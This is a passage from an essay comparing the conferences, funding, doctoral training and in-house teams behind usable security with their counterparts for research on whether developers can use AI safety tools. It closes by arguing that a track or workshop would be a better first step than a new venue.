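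The same agenda includes the question of how to represent and communicate uncertainty about safety so that people make appropriate decisions, a problem similar to the one Chrome's team faced with certificate warnings. It also covers the biases of people who judge AI systems' work, and whether an intervention preserves human agency, which researchers might measure by how much better a person does with the AI than alone. Schmidt Sciences also offers grant holders help from software engineers. With that help, a laboratory could turn its code into something other people can install, but it still wouldn't know whether they install it correctly.

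### Training

Usable security had Carnegie Mellon's doctoral programme, while AI safety relies more on shorter programmes outside universities. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs people who want to work in AI safety with experienced mentors.

Most MATS participants do research, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a place for someone who wants to learn grantmaking. The participant works in the San Francisco Bay Area with Jake Mendel, a programme officer at the funder. The tasks include investigating applications, interviewing outside experts, and finding neglected projects and encouraging people to apply. The participant may also write a section of a future call for proposals. Someone who knew the usable security literature could use that section to propose developer ergonomics as a subject, but the description does not mention usability, and one mentor's project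 is little evidence of what the rest of the programme teaches.

Public money also funds training. NSF expects its scholarship programme in AI and cybersecurity to support up to 25 projects a year, with up to $2.5 million for each scholarship project. Coefficient Giving accepts proposals for training and mentorship in AI governance. A university could presumably include user studies in a course funded by the NSF programme. Carnegie Mellon's grant was more specific, so its students could expect to look for academic jobs as specialists in usable security.

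### The equivalents compared

The table compares the institutions that supported usable security with those in AI safety that support research on whether developers can use its methods.

| Institution | Usable security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated venue | Present: SOUPS has met every year since 2005 | Not found: the Safe AI workshop and CAIN come closest |
| Named funding | Present: NSF names it in its main security call and reserves some awards for it in a smaller programme | Partial: NSF's archived call defined success by what developers could explain, and Schmidt Sciences asks how to communicate uncertainty, but neither names usability |
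| Doctoral training | Present: NSF funded a programme at Carnegie Mellon from 2009 | Not found: MATS is not a doctoral programme, and NSF's scholarships cover AI and cybersecurity in general |
| In-house authority | Present: Chrome's Enamel team could write, test and release new warnings | Partial: engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI have changed prompts and defaults, but no usability team has been identified |
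| Replication | Partial: SOUPS invites replications, but a search of 13 venues found only 24 in ten years | Not found: there are few original studies to repeat |

"Not found" is a weaker claim than "absent", since a professor can, for example, supervise a thesis on guardrails without a special programme. The entries on funding and in-house authority are also a matter of judgement. A stricter reader could mark funding "not found", because an applicant would have to work out that a developer study was eligible. In-house authority could be marked "present" on a more generous reading, because Anthropic's engineers could change their product's defaults, just as Enamel could.

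The comparison is harsh on AI safety because usable security got its doctoral programme ten years after Adams and Sasse's article, and work on AI safety tools for developers is much less than ten years old. However, AI safety could have copied institutions that usable security had to invent.

### Would a separate venue help?

The best argument for a separate meeting is that it could bring together referees with different expertise. The first SOUPS put security and HCI experts on one committee, and the guardrail study would need a similar mix. A SaTML referee could judge whether the team had tried realistic attacks on the chatbots, and a SOUPS referee could judge whether an afternoon was long enough for the task and whether students could stand in for professional developers.

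Researchers can also come to take a subject more seriously because a conference covers it. Doctoral students need publications, and a supervisor may steer them away from a project if no call for papers mentions its subject. The founders of new conferences evidently think this recognition matters. IEEE described one purpose of the 2025 SaTML meeting as helping to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community". Machine learning researchers already had large conferences, and security researchers had their own, but the organisers saw a need for one that brought the two groups together.

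A dedicated venue would also suit research on some safety tools better than existing conferences do. A study of Inspect, for example, does not quite fit usable security, and CAIN's reviewers might consider it too focused on the model. The researchers could probably get it accepted somewhere by emphasising different parts of the work, but they might have to leave out what mattered most to AI safety.

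One argument against a new specialist conference is that developer-centred security developed mostly at general security conferences. The study that led curl to change its certificate setting appeared at one, and few SOUPS papers have such a clear link to a product. If the purpose is to get safer defaults into software, a conference that engineers already follow may be more useful than a new one.

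This history weakens the case for a separate venue less than it seems to, because some of the later experimenters had trained at Carnegie Mellon or taken part in SOUPS. General security conferences therefore benefited from skills that usable security's own institutions had helped to spread. But the history also suggests that a new subject can draw on those skills, and on referees who have seen experiments on programmers before.

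A new conference also needs enough good papers every year and volunteers to run it. In *SCP 2026*, Hammouchi (2026) announced that two established European meetings on the human side of security, EuroUSEC and STAST, had merged into a single conference in Luxembourg on 2–3 September. Hammouchi described both as successful and gave no financial reason for the merger. A *Call for Papers* for a usable security conference on the same dates, apparently the same event, welcomed replications and negative results. A researcher who repeats someone else's guardrail study could therefore submit it there without waiting for an AI safety venue.

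Slow publication is a problem for any annual conference. SOUPS set a paper deadline of 12 February 2026 for a meeting that began on 23 August. A researcher who submitted a study of how people approve each command in Claude Code would have presented it just after Anthropic made auto mode the default. The findings could still help designers of permission prompts for other agents, but they would have been more useful to Anthropic in the spring. A preprint or direct conversation with the product team would have been quicker.

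Research on whether developers can use AI safety tools could have a track at a broader conference instead of a conference of its own. ACM's *Call for Papers* for TRUST 2027, a conference on trustworthy AI, covers subjects from the verification of AI systems to secure ways of deploying models. In ACM's *Call for Emerging Area Track Proposals*, the organisers offer to add refereed tracks on "emerging or underserved areas". Such a track would give authors a refereed publication and some specialist referees, while the main conference would handle the organisation and provide a wider audience.

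A track or a workshop looks like a better first step than a separate venue. Usable security started with two workshops before the first SOUPS. AI safety does not yet have an obvious backlog of developer studies. Research on permission prompts is growing, but it already fits at SOUPS and CHI. For user studies of guardrails and testing tools, funding would probably help more at first than another place to publish. The argument for a separate venue would be much stronger if committees were rejecting good studies as out of scope, but no conference seems to publish figures that would show whether this is happening.
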